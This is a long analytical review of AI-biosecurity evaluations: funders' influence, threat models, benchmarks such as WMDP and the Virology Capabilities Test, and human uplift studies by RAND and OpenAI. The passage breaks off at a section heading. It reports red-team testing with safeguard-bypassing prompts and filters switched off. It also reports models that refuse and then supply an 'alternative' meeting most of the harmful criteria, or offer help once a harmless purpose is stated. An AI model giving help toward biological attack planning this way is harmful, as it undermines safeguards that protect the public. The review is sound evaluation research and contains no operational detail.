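Three other projects define the danger differently. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is about terrorism. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short update that adds AI to the Commission's list of technologies for defence against biological threats. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rates specialised tools by how dangerous they could be. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the index's results.

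| Project | Scale of harm | Attackers | AI models | Misuse or accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Epidemics and pandemics, plus local threats | Mentions states, groups and individuals, but assesses tools | Tools trained on biological data | Mainly misuse |
| CSIS | Biological attacks, with pandemics the main worry about design tools | Terrorists, including novices | Chatbots and design tools | Misuse |
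| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | All biological threats | People with modest training, and unnamed adversaries | Chatbots and design tools | Misuse, within a programme that covers every source |
| Global Risk Index | Includes pandemic pathogens | Malicious users in general | Design tools | Misuse |

None of the four focuses mainly on state weapons programmes. This may be because a state can hire experts, so a chatbot adds less to its abilities. It may also be because much of the evidence about such programmes is secret, which makes them a poor subject for a public report. Accidents also receive little attention, although a well-meaning scientist could cause harm by mistake with the same tools.

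CSIS bases much of its argument about chatbots on assessments by the companies that make them. It quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known threats, and describes similar warnings from Anthropic. It also cites SecureBio's virology test. A developer can influence a think tank's agenda without giving it any money, because the developer decides what to test and which results to publish. This could bias the evidence in either direction, because a company may prefer to publish reassuring results, or alarming ones that make it look powerful and responsible.

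The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also cites OpenAI to support its points about AI's value for defence and about sharing threat information with companies. When it calls for standard benchmarks, it cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped to fund. Ideas from a company-funded project can reach policy advice even if the company doesn't fund the advisers, and neither citation is evidence that money influenced the Commission.

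*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) covers the specialised tools that most tests of chatbots leave out. It calls these tools a "different threat surface" from language models. Of 57 advanced tools, it rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need a closer look.

The share depends on how the researchers chose the 57 tools, so it does not show that half of all biological AI tools are worrying. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. A public ranking could be an information hazard, but secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether a different selection would give a lower figure. RAND is now building a successor to the index, and will publish summaries but share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

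The documents also differ in what they disclose about funding. The National Academies list the National Academy of Sciences, the Department of Defense and the Army Research Office as funders, give the contract number, and add that the conclusions do not necessarily reflect the funders' views. The Commission's update has no funding statement, and RAND's page about the index lists no funder. Readers cannot tell from either of those two documents who paid for the work or whether a sponsor affected its scope.

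### The case for putting pandemics first

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues give the fullest argument for starting with the worst outcomes. Testing every AI model for every possible biological accident or crime would take an enormous effort, so testers need to set priorities. A toxin or a disease that does not spread between people can kill many, but the harm is self-limiting. A transmissible pathogen can keep spreading long after the attack, and governments may have to impose severe restrictions to stop it. Pannu and colleagues therefore want testers to look first for abilities that could help someone cause a pandemic.

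Pannu and colleagues include accidents as well as deliberate attacks in this priority, along with comparable outbreaks in animals and plants. They want tests to focus on what a model can do rather than on official lists of dangerous pathogens, because nobody can predict which pathogen a future attacker would choose.

They also argue on practical grounds that a narrow set of tests would leave most biological research alone, whereas trying to restrict everything that might be harmful would hold up useful science. They admit that their approach departs from normal laboratory safety practice, which focuses more on smaller accidents because those happen more often.

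The case for giving priority to pandemic attacks depends on how likely they are. Suppose that, over ten years, there is a 10% chance of a small attack that kills 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic attack that kills 10 million. The expected number of deaths is 1 for the small attack and 1,000 for the pandemic, so the pandemic deserves priority even though it is far less likely. But if the chance of the pandemic attack is 1 in 100 million, its expected deaths fall to 0.1, and the small attack matters more. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability, so people who accept this reasoning can still reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they expect AI to make pandemic attacks much easier.

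The size of a risk also differs from the amount AI adds to it. The Academies' committee found that AI tools could already help with toxins but could not design a new virus. On that evidence, AI was adding more to the risk of small attacks than to the risk of pandemics. Those who prioritize pandemics could reply that testers should look for a dangerous ability before it arrives, which is the purpose of the committee's if-then strategy. Both points are fair, and together they support some testing at each scale, with most of the effort going to pandemics only if AI seems reasonably close to being able to help cause one.

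Pannu and colleagues also point out that US policy in 2024 gave its strictest oversight to research on potential pandemic pathogens. This is weaker support, because policies change. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that the White House released a new policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. A government and researchers can also share a priority because the same experts advised both.

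### The charge that a few funders narrow the field

Critics argue that a small group of donors and researchers has made its own worries look like the natural priorities of AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The paper traces much of the field to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

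Ahmed and colleagues examine four parts of this community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might, without being told what view to hold, discover the field on a forum, take career advice from its members, win a prize for work on a question they care about, and then join an organisation that the same donors support.

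If the argument holds for biology, research would favor pandemics over smaller attacks, because a pandemic could do lasting damage to humanity. Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety in general, however. Their work makes the mechanism plausible, but they did not measure how much it affected research on biological weapons, or what that research would have covered with other funders.

An exercise run for NTI is a closer example. Severance, O'Prey and Teran (2025) built it around a fictional pandemic that attackers caused with the help of AI, and they credit Open Philanthropy with making the project possible. According to NTI, the experts who took part found the scenario plausible and thought it called for action soon. Their judgement is useful, but an exercise that begins with a pandemic cannot show whether a smaller attack is more likely. If several donors fund exercises of this kind and none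 funds exercises about smaller attacks, officials will hear far more about pandemics than the evidence justifies.

Military funders have had a similar position in synthetic biology, a neighbouring field. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* reports that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent $110 million on synthetic biology in 2014. That was almost 60% of all US funding for the field that year, and the Department of Defense as a whole provided 67%. Researchers who needed money had a strong reason to propose work that the military wanted. But much of the work might not have happened without DARPA, in which case the agency enlarged the field as well as steering it.

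Early in 2025, Pannu and colleagues found that the few biosecurity studies of AI models mostly dealt with chatbots. Nobody outside the developers had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, a gap the Global Risk Index has since partly filled. Money may partly explain the focus on chatbots, because the companies that make them can pay for tests, while academics develop many of the biological models. But chatbots are also easier to test, since anyone can type a question into one.

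The four projects in the table only partly support the charge that the research is narrow. A study sponsored by the Department of Defense put pandemics first, so that priority cannot come from Open Philanthropy alone. After COVID-19, many people would have worried about pandemics regardless of who funded the work. The Commission covers threats from every source, and the roundtable funded by the Future of Life Institute discussed accidents as well as attacks.

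### Do funders choose people who already agree with them?

Another explanation for the match between donors' priorities and researchers' conclusions is that the donors may have picked people they already agreed with, in which case the money did not change anyone's mind.

The reference list of Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues' paper gives this explanation some support. It includes a 2022 article in *Science*, co-written by three of the paper's authors, that called for stronger oversight of risky research on pathogens. Their concern about such research therefore predates the recent wave of money for testing AI. The list also includes a 2019 paper on information hazards by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Gigi Gronvall and others. Snyder-Beattie later recommended Open Philanthropy's biosecurity gift to RAND, and Gronvall sat on the National Academies committee, so the donor's adviser had published with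 at least one prominent researcher in the same small field years before.

Researchers who agreed with a funder before it supported them may still have been influenced by money, because an earlier grant could have shaped their views. Researchers may also choose subjects with future funders in mind. Someone who hopes to apply for a grant next year has a reason to publish on a topic the funder favors now, and an outsider who looked only at dates would conclude that the interest came before the money.

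Funders can change a field by choosing whom to support, even if every researcher is sincere and none changes their mind. Suppose five research groups study pandemics and five study smaller attacks. A donor funds the five pandemic groups, and each uses the money to start two more groups like itself. The share of groups that study pandemics rises from 50% to 75% (15 of 20). An official who asks the field for advice will then hear a different balance of opinion, and may mistake it for a consensus based on evidence.

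Expert committees face the same difficulty even when no donor is involved. One co-chair of the Academies' committee came from the Institute for Protein Design, and other members worked at Microsoft and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Committees need people who understand the technology, but some of those people work for organisations that build or use it. A committee without such ties would probably know less about the subject.

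Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If both groups held similar views beforehand and the winners then moved towards the funder's priorities, the money probably influenced them. If the views stayed the same but only the winners remained in the field, selection would be the better explanation. The study would need the names of unsuccessful applicants and the funders' reasons for rejecting them, which funders rarely publish.

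## How benchmark designs reflect their makers' and sponsors' questions

After a funder and a research group agree on a threat, someone has to turn it into questions that a computer or an expert can mark. Four prominent benchmarks made between 2024 and 2026 did this very differently, testing knowledge of biology, laboratory troubleshooting, attack planning, and the use of scientific software. Each choice of what to test implies a view of what stops an attacker, and the scores are hard to interpret without knowing that view.

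### WMDP: testing for hazardous knowledge

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) in 2024. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMDP's biosecurity part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The paper does not name a funder for WMDP, so it gives no basis for linking the benchmark's design to one.

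A proxy question covers something close to dangerous knowledge but not the knowledge itself, so the makers can measure a model without publishing instructions for attackers. The title of the WMDP paper also mentions "unlearning", which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. To check whether unlearning has worked, researchers need to test a model repeatedly, and a computer can mark multiple-choice answers at almost no cost. The makers' research question probably explains much of the format.

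WMDP treats missing knowledge as the attacker's main obstacle. Ackerman and colleagues object that it focuses on sophisticated threats, although attackers with little skill are more likely to try and have more to gain from a model's help. They also argue that a total score can mislead, because a model might fail three-quarters of the questions on practical know-how and still answer the rest well enough to give fairly complete instructions for one task. Ackerman and colleagues were building a competing benchmark, so they had a reason to stress WMDP's weaknesses, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

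They give no human score for WMDP either. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and an attacker with a search engine should easily beat that. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, while studies of several models found no significant uplift over internet access alone. Those studies may have missed a modest effect, but a model could evidently do well on WMDP when nobody could show that such models helped people much. WMDP's questions are only a proxy, as its full name (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) indicates. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and WMDP matters here mainly because later benchmark makers reacted to it.

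### The Virology Capabilities Test: testing for practical skill

The Center for AI Safety also worked on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025. The Center's newsletter *AISN 52 an expert virology benchmark* credits the test to a team drawn mainly from the Center and SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* records the Forum's support for the test.

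VCT tests practical skill, specifically whether a model can work out what went wrong when an experiment gives a strange result. Such a problem may stop even an attacker who has read the right papers. According to SecureBio, the questions cover basic, visual and tacit knowledge (know-how that people usually learn at the bench), and some include original photographs or microscope images. SecureBio chose methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. These exclusions make the test safer to share, but they also mean that a high score is evidence of ability in work close to the dangerous work rather than in the dangerous work itself.

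VCT has a human baseline, which is a score from people to compare with the model's score. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the experts on questions in each expert's field.

The experts answered questions matched to their own specialities, so their low scores can't easily be blamed on unfamiliar subjects. But they still missed almost four in five, which makes them an odd baseline. The questions may be exceptionally hard. The marking may also be strict, since some of SecureBio's tests require a model to select every correct option. And laboratories may disagree about the best way to rescue an experiment. The average score alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

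Models have since improved. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off. It scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored them all. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored about 61%, but that score excludes questions it refused to answer, so the nine-point difference may not all be progress.

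The Center for AI Safety's newsletter took the first results to suggest that AI had overtaken experts in practical virology knowledge. This is fair for written troubleshooting, but the test did not require models to carry out experiments. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio's AI work, call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question", but companies and officials are already using the scores. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models or risks, and that VCT came up throughout a congressional hearing.

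### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark: testing the whole attack

Two private firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, described the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark in a series of papers in 2025. The Forum's announcement also lists this benchmark. The first paper in the series has no funding statement, and neither does the third, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025). Although the Forum itself disclosed the grant, someone who read only those two papers would not learn that it had helped pay for the work.

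This benchmark has the broadest threat model of the four. Its attackers range from a small extremist cell to a state, and its questions cover planning and secrecy as well as biology. The makers say they found in earlier experiments that models helped a lot with planning and secrecy, but that confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing those experiments.

Ten biosecurity experts first divided an attack into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Their current or past employers included the White House science office, the FBI and Johns Hopkins University. Seven experts and eight people without relevant expertise then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers merged duplicates and removed questions that were incomprehensible, easy to answer without AI, or about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. They used these to develop the final 1,010 prompts, which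 they checked against ordinary search tools.

The baseline is a search engine, and no group of people took the test for comparison. The makers treat a good answer as a sign of uplift because an ordinary search could not easily supply it. But one of their four reasons for keeping a prompt was that finding the information might take several hours. Saving an attacker that time is a form of uplift, as Ackerman and colleagues point out, but it helps much less than making an impossible task possible.

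In the pilot, the researchers tested an unnamed open-source model using prompts intended to get around its safeguards, and it refused only 8.1% of the benchmark. Fifteen experts then rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept them. The model received an overall grade of B+ or A-, depending on how cautious the assessor wanted to be, and the researchers concluded that it posed a relatively low risk.

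The benchmark's makers say that, as far as they know, nobody involved has ever planned a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. They also acknowledge that the benchmark covers only bacteria and leaves out models connected to advanced biological tools. Ackerman and colleagues say benchmarks are insufficient on their own and should accompany red-team exercises.

### RAND's test: operating biological software

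RAND's 2026 test of AI agents covers part of that gap. Unlike the two papers on the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, RAND's report includes a funding statement, described earlier. Its threat model is someone with a background in the life sciences who can't operate specialised biological software. An agent might remove that obstacle by choosing a program and running it for them. Lee and colleagues don't specify the attacker's budget. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, gives an example of a more exact threat model, a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000.

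Members of the research team wrote the 61 questions in the first part of the test, which ask which program suits a task. Of these, 32 ask about a program's function in isolation and 29 add a realistic goal that involves some risk. Each agent answered every question twice, once by choosing from 53 programs and once without a list. The researchers built the questions around tools that the Global Risk Index had rated as state of the art. Because the index's list of tools is private, outsiders can't fully check the selection behind this test either.

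Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions with a list. Many scores on the realistic scenarios were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain some of the drop, but accuracy was also lower on the questions the models answered. Lee and colleagues caution that the two sets have different content, so the scenarios may be harder.

In the second part, agents tried to operate two programs, one that predicts how viruses might change to escape immunity and one that redesigns proteins. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of a task. Many of the models that did not refuse succeeded often, and failures frequently came from a single mistake, such as mishandling a data file. The researchers also gave some agents more biological information, to imitate a user with more expertise. Results improved on one protein and got worse on another, with no consistent benefit elsewhere.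 All of this work was done on computers, and nobody tested whether the redesigned proteins would function.

RAND did not test any humans. Lee and colleagues write that their scenario questions "measure the marginal uplift" an agent may provide in choosing software, but later acknowledge that they would need baselines from experts and non-experts to determine the degree of uplift. The later statement is right, because the test measures only what agents can do, and a biologist with a search engine might have chosen the same programs.

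Lee and colleagues also say that their test probably underestimates the risk, because an attacker could correct an agent's mistakes as it worked or try to get around a refusal, and the test allowed neither. They don't know the effect of testing only two programs in isolation, or of agents detecting that they were in a test.

### How baselines and difficulty change the headline

*ABC-Bench* (2026), the paper behind another SecureBio benchmark, recommends "precisely specified human baselines" because they are critical for judging what a model adds. If last year's model answered 45 of 100 questions correctly on a hypothetical test and this year's answered 55, those scores alone would not show whether either model did better than people.

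| Comparison | Score | Last year's model (45) | This year's model (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts working alone from memory | 30 | 15 points ahead | 25 points ahead |
| Novices with a search engine | 50 | 5 points behind | 5 points ahead |
| A free model that anyone can already use | 54 | 9 points behind | 1 point ahead |
| Teams of experts with a full day and internet access | 70 | 25 points behind | 15 points behind |

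Using the same 55 answers, someone who saw only the first row could correctly say that AI far outperforms experts, and a developer could correctly cite the third row to say that its new model changes almost nothing. The second row comes closest to what a government worried about novices wants to know, but even that row doesn't measure uplift, because a novice might misunderstand the model's correct answers or ask the wrong questions.

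Reflection's trial of its Beam model, described earlier, compared two models, as in the third row. *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither gives novices material uplift, but this kind of comparison can't establish that on its own.

Difficulty filtering can also widen the gap between models and people. Suppose the makers of the invented test started with 200 questions and discarded 100 because the experts working alone answered them all correctly. Those experts scored 130 on the original 200, or 65%. If this year's model had answered 80 of the discarded questions correctly, it would have scored 135, or 67.5%. Filtering therefore widened the model's lead from 2.5 percentage points to 25. Makers have a good reason to drop easy questions, which can't distinguish between strong models, but the 25-point gap applies only to the questions that people found hard.

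The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark filters its prompts against search engines instead of people, leaving out questions that a search could easily answer. A model that answers 10% of the remaining prompts dangerously well would therefore not necessarily help with 10% of what an attacker needs to know.

Comparisons between models and experts also depend on how many questions each expert answers. SecureBio often gives experts only part of a test. On its most advanced biology benchmark, the only person who beat GPT-5.5 had answered two questions in their field. SecureBio discloses this, but the claim that a model outperforms every expert is stronger if each expert answered enough questions that luck had little effect on their score.

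Proxy questions, which ask about a harmless substitute for the real threat, are a further source of error, and the direction of the error is hard to predict. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark paper notes that the public literature has less practical laboratory detail about the most dangerous pathogens than about common ones, but more history of their use as weapons. A test that uses a substitute may therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's knowledge of the real threat.

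### Refusals

A model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. Counting refusals as failures makes such a model look less capable than it is, while leaving them out may base the score on an unusual selection of questions. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered in a test about high-concern human pathogens, but it had refused more than 90% of the test's questions.

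Latch.bio, a company with its own biology benchmark, leaves refusals out of its main score because a model can demonstrate a capability only on questions it attempts. Lee and colleagues count refusals as failures but mark them separately in their charts. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers expected to be among the most capable models, refused or hit a filter on nearly all tasks involving viral proteins. Even with refusals marked, the test therefore provides very little evidence about how well either model could do that work.

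SecureBio has a better way to deal with refusals, but it needs a developer's help. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI provided both a version representative of the planned release and one without refusals. RAND reached closed models through the developers' ordinary interfaces and had no way past the refusals. Its funding statement names no AI developer as a donor to the study, but financial independence did not give RAND the access that OpenAI gave SecureBio.

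The label "refusal" can be misleading. On one planning task, GPT-5.5 began every attempt by refusing, but then often supplied an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Lee and colleagues saw a model decline a request and offer to help if the user stated a harmless purpose. Testers who automatically mark such responses as failures would miss the help they contain.

### Pass marks

The pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has two thresholds for judging whether a score is worrying, one for cautious assessors and a higher one for more tolerant assessors. These are 6 and 8 on its 10-point scales, and 55 and 70 for the weighted risk score.

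| Measure | Answers at or above the cautious threshold | Answers at or above the tolerant threshold | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 87.7% | 62.8% | F, F |
| Complete | 42.3% | 13.0% | C, B |
| Dangerous to the public | 17.8% | 5.0% | A, A |
| Either dangerous, or both accurate and complete | 47.6% | 14.3% | C, B |
| Dangerous, accurate and complete | 10.0% | 1.0% | A, A |
| Weighted risk score | 10.1% | 1.6% | A, A |

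The same answers get grades ranging from F to A. The overall grades combine the last three rows, two of which require an answer to do badly on several measures. That requirement is sensible because an accurate answer to a vague question may be harmless. But under the cautious threshold, nearly half of the answers count as worrying on the "either" measure, which the overall B+ does not show.

The weighted score also depends on judgements about how to combine the ratings. Before the adjustment for refusals, the calculation appears to be:

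Risk = (1 − acceptance penalty) × (1 + novelty boost) × [(danger × 5) + (accuracy × completeness ÷ 2)]

The paper prints a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. At the pilot's average ratings (3.43 for danger, 7.32 for accuracy and 4.75 for completeness), multiplying would give about 298 before the adjustments. Adding gives about 34.5, close to the reported average of 32.8, so the researchers probably added. If so, half of the score comes from the experts' opinion of the danger. The researchers also reduce the score for models that refuse more often. That makes sense for a chatbot on a company's website, but less for an open model like the one in the pilot, because a user may be able to remove its safeguards.

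The paper's breakdown by category contains a larger discrepancy. It reports that between 75.9% and 94.4% of answers in each category reached the cautious threshold on the "either" measure, and gives every category an F. These figures can't be right, because an answer meets this measure only if it is accurate and either dangerous or complete, and the dangerous and complete answers together make up at most 60.1% of all answers. The breakdown may have left out completeness. Someone who read only that page would think the model had failed in every category, although the overall result is a C.

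*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that a judgement based on a threshold can become obsolete within months as models improve. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of models' scores over time, partly to detect when models have become too good for a test to distinguish between them.

### Which choices came from sponsors?

Of all the decisions in a benchmark's design, the choice of subject has the closest documented link to a sponsor. The Frontier Model Forum supported tests on viruses and bacteria, so the AI companies behind it had some say in which threats got a standard measure. Even so, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights may have proposed the topics.

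The link between the Forum and the details of the designs is much weaker. The Forum supported both VCT and the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which differ in almost every other way. VCT compares models with virologists on narrow laboratory problems, while the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark covers an entire attack and uses a search engine as its baseline. If the Forum had required a common design, the two would probably be more alike. It may have wanted complementary tests, but that would not explain most of the differences.

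Some features of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark suit AI developers, who can enter the prompts directly into a model, get a letter grade, and require a particular grade before releasing it. The makers say they wanted a practical tool for developers, which is enough to explain these features without any pressure from the Forum. The pilot results were also not especially flattering to the model, as the researchers gave it an F for accuracy and called its refusal rate "concerningly low".

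The pilot used an open-source model partly because it was cheaper. When experts' ratings were far apart, the researchers discarded the outliers instead of bringing the experts to agreement, to save time and money. They report that this changed the median scores by less than 2%. For safety, VCT leaves out overtly hazardous material, and RAND and the makers of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark withheld some of their questions or details.

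A benchmark's design probably depends at least as much on its makers' expertise as on their funding. SecureBio employs virologists and wrote a test of virology. The team behind the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark had studied terrorism, so it included secrecy and the choice of target. RAND had an index of biological tools and tested whether AI agents could use them. Each group could have chosen a design that suited its skills without a sponsor's suggestion. The groups would also benefit if their own kind of test became the standard, even if all their grants came from donors with no stake in AI. SecureBio, for example, already licenses its evaluations to AI developers.

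A sponsor could most easily influence a result when the makers choose a pass mark, because a small change can alter the verdict without changing any of the answers. Ackerman and colleagues do not say whether they chose their thresholds of 6 and 8 before or after they saw the experts' ratings. A dated plan, published before the ratings came in, would have ruled out any adjustment of the thresholds to suit the result.

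## Who paid for the studies with human participants, and what they found

A benchmark tests only the model, so it can't show how much the model would help a person. Uplift studies can, but they take weeks of people's time, and few organisations can pay for one. RAND, OpenAI and a research group called Active Site have each published a study in which people attempted biology tasks with or without language models. RAND paid for its study with gifts and its own income, OpenAI evidently funded its own, and Active Site had grants from an AI industry body, a biosecurity non-profit and a charitable foundation. None reported a statistically significant difference between participants with and without models on its main measure.

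### RAND's red-team study

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 15 teams of three people to plan a biological attack on paper. Twenty-seven of the participants worked for RAND and 18 for Gryphon Scientific, a US biosecurity firm. Each team received one of four scenarios and had seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per person.

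The main comparison covered 12 of the teams. Four had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two language models, which RAND didn't name. RAND used the other three teams, which all had a model, to study people with different backgrounds.

Eight experts, two of them from RAND and two from Gryphon, scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Half judged the biology and half judged the operation, such as how the attackers would avoid detection. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan with unworkable biology couldn't score well on logistics alone.

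The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 0.22 points lower, at 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.

The study had so few teams that it could detect only a large effect. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about 1 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would have required ten times as many teams. The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. This is evidence against a large improvement but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

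Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two of the extra teams used the same model on the same scenario. One had a lot of experience with language models and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. The other had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 1.25, the lowest. The top score is somewhat inflated, because only four experts scored that team's plan and the score didn't go through a round of discussion that lowered the others by more than half a point on average.

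The models also had their safeguards on. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The study therefore tested the models as the public could use them in summer 2023, and didn't measure what they could have done without safeguards.

In its funding statement, RAND credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" but names no donors. Open Philanthropy was making large gifts to RAND at the time, so its money may have contributed, but the statement is too vague to confirm this. Mouton and colleagues also thank "AI laboratories and industry partners" for secure access to the models, so developers helped with the study, although the funding statement doesn't list any of them as funders.

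### How RAND described the work before and after the result

RAND had announced the project three months earlier, before it had results. In an interim report with the same main title, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) found that AI could generate "concerning text" and left the question of its practical effect to future research. RAND's newsletter promoting the report, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), warned that AI might let attackers succeed where others had failed for lack of knowledge. The news site DailyAI quotes the interim report as saying that language models "could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack". DailyAI also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that RAND had oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon.

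The final report was much more reassuring, with Mouton and colleagues concluding that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites a broader claim from RAND's press material, that language models do not add to the danger of biological attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. He thinks this claim may be overstated because RAND tested only planning. The small number of teams is another reason for caution, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

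RAND first drew attention to a danger it hadn't yet measured, then took too much reassurance from a small study. This pattern fits poorly with the view that donors wanted RAND to sound the alarm, since RAND published the null result within months and publicised it.

Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon, a partner in the project, gave a US Senate forum a different account of the results in December 2023. He wrote in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) that teams with a model planned the operational side "significantly better". In RAND's final figures, the difference was not statistically significant. Teams with a model scored 0.31 points higher on operations (p = 0.41). For the better of the two models, the gain was 0.88 points (p = 0.14).

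Casagrande called the finding preliminary, and he may have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense or relied on earlier scores. By then Gryphon had spent most of the year working with Anthropic and other developers on biological testing. That business gave the firm a reason to consider the danger serious, but Gryphon also had direct experience of what the models could do, and that experience could explain his view equally well.

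### OpenAI's study with Gryphon Scientific

Gryphon also worked on OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published at the end of January 2024. The study included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version.

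Gryphon's specialists wrote five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. They graded the written answers without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. Casagrande is a listed author of the study, so he and his firm contributed to both early studies.

In OpenAI's study, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift."

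That last statement depends on how OpenAI set its threshold. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but someone who makes many comparisons will probably find a few below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which makes 50 combinations. If it counted all 50, a result would have needed a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, which needs no such correction.

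The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used this correction, though he guessed it was an honest mistake. The correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible relationships without knowing what they expect to find, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, which was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI's own reasoning supports his main point. It wanted the test to work as a tripwire and wrote that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm, but the correction sets a stricter threshold, which makes a real effect easier to miss.

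Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He notes that biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the GPT-4 group could have done better on every task because it happened to include more skilled biologists. He also notes that four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the level of concern on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, there would still be about a 17% chance that at least four of those five successes were in the GPT-4 group.

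Another problem, according to Walsh, is that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew most of the process could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This scoring affected both groups, but it may have hidden some of the help GPT-4 gave.

OpenAI's publication has no funding statement. The company ran the study and, according to Walsh, paid experts $100 an hour, so it presumably covered the cost. It also built the model, chose the statistical method and wrote the conclusion. OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose the statistical correction before or after seeing the data, which a plan registered in advance would have shown. But it did publish the footnote that its critics relied on, which it could have left out if it had been determined to hide the result.

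Walsh expects people to see a conflict of interest in such studies for as long as AI companies pay for them. But he adds that a grant doesn't give a non-profit access to unreleased or modified models. RAND's teams lost time to refusals that the biologists in OpenAI's study largely avoided.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

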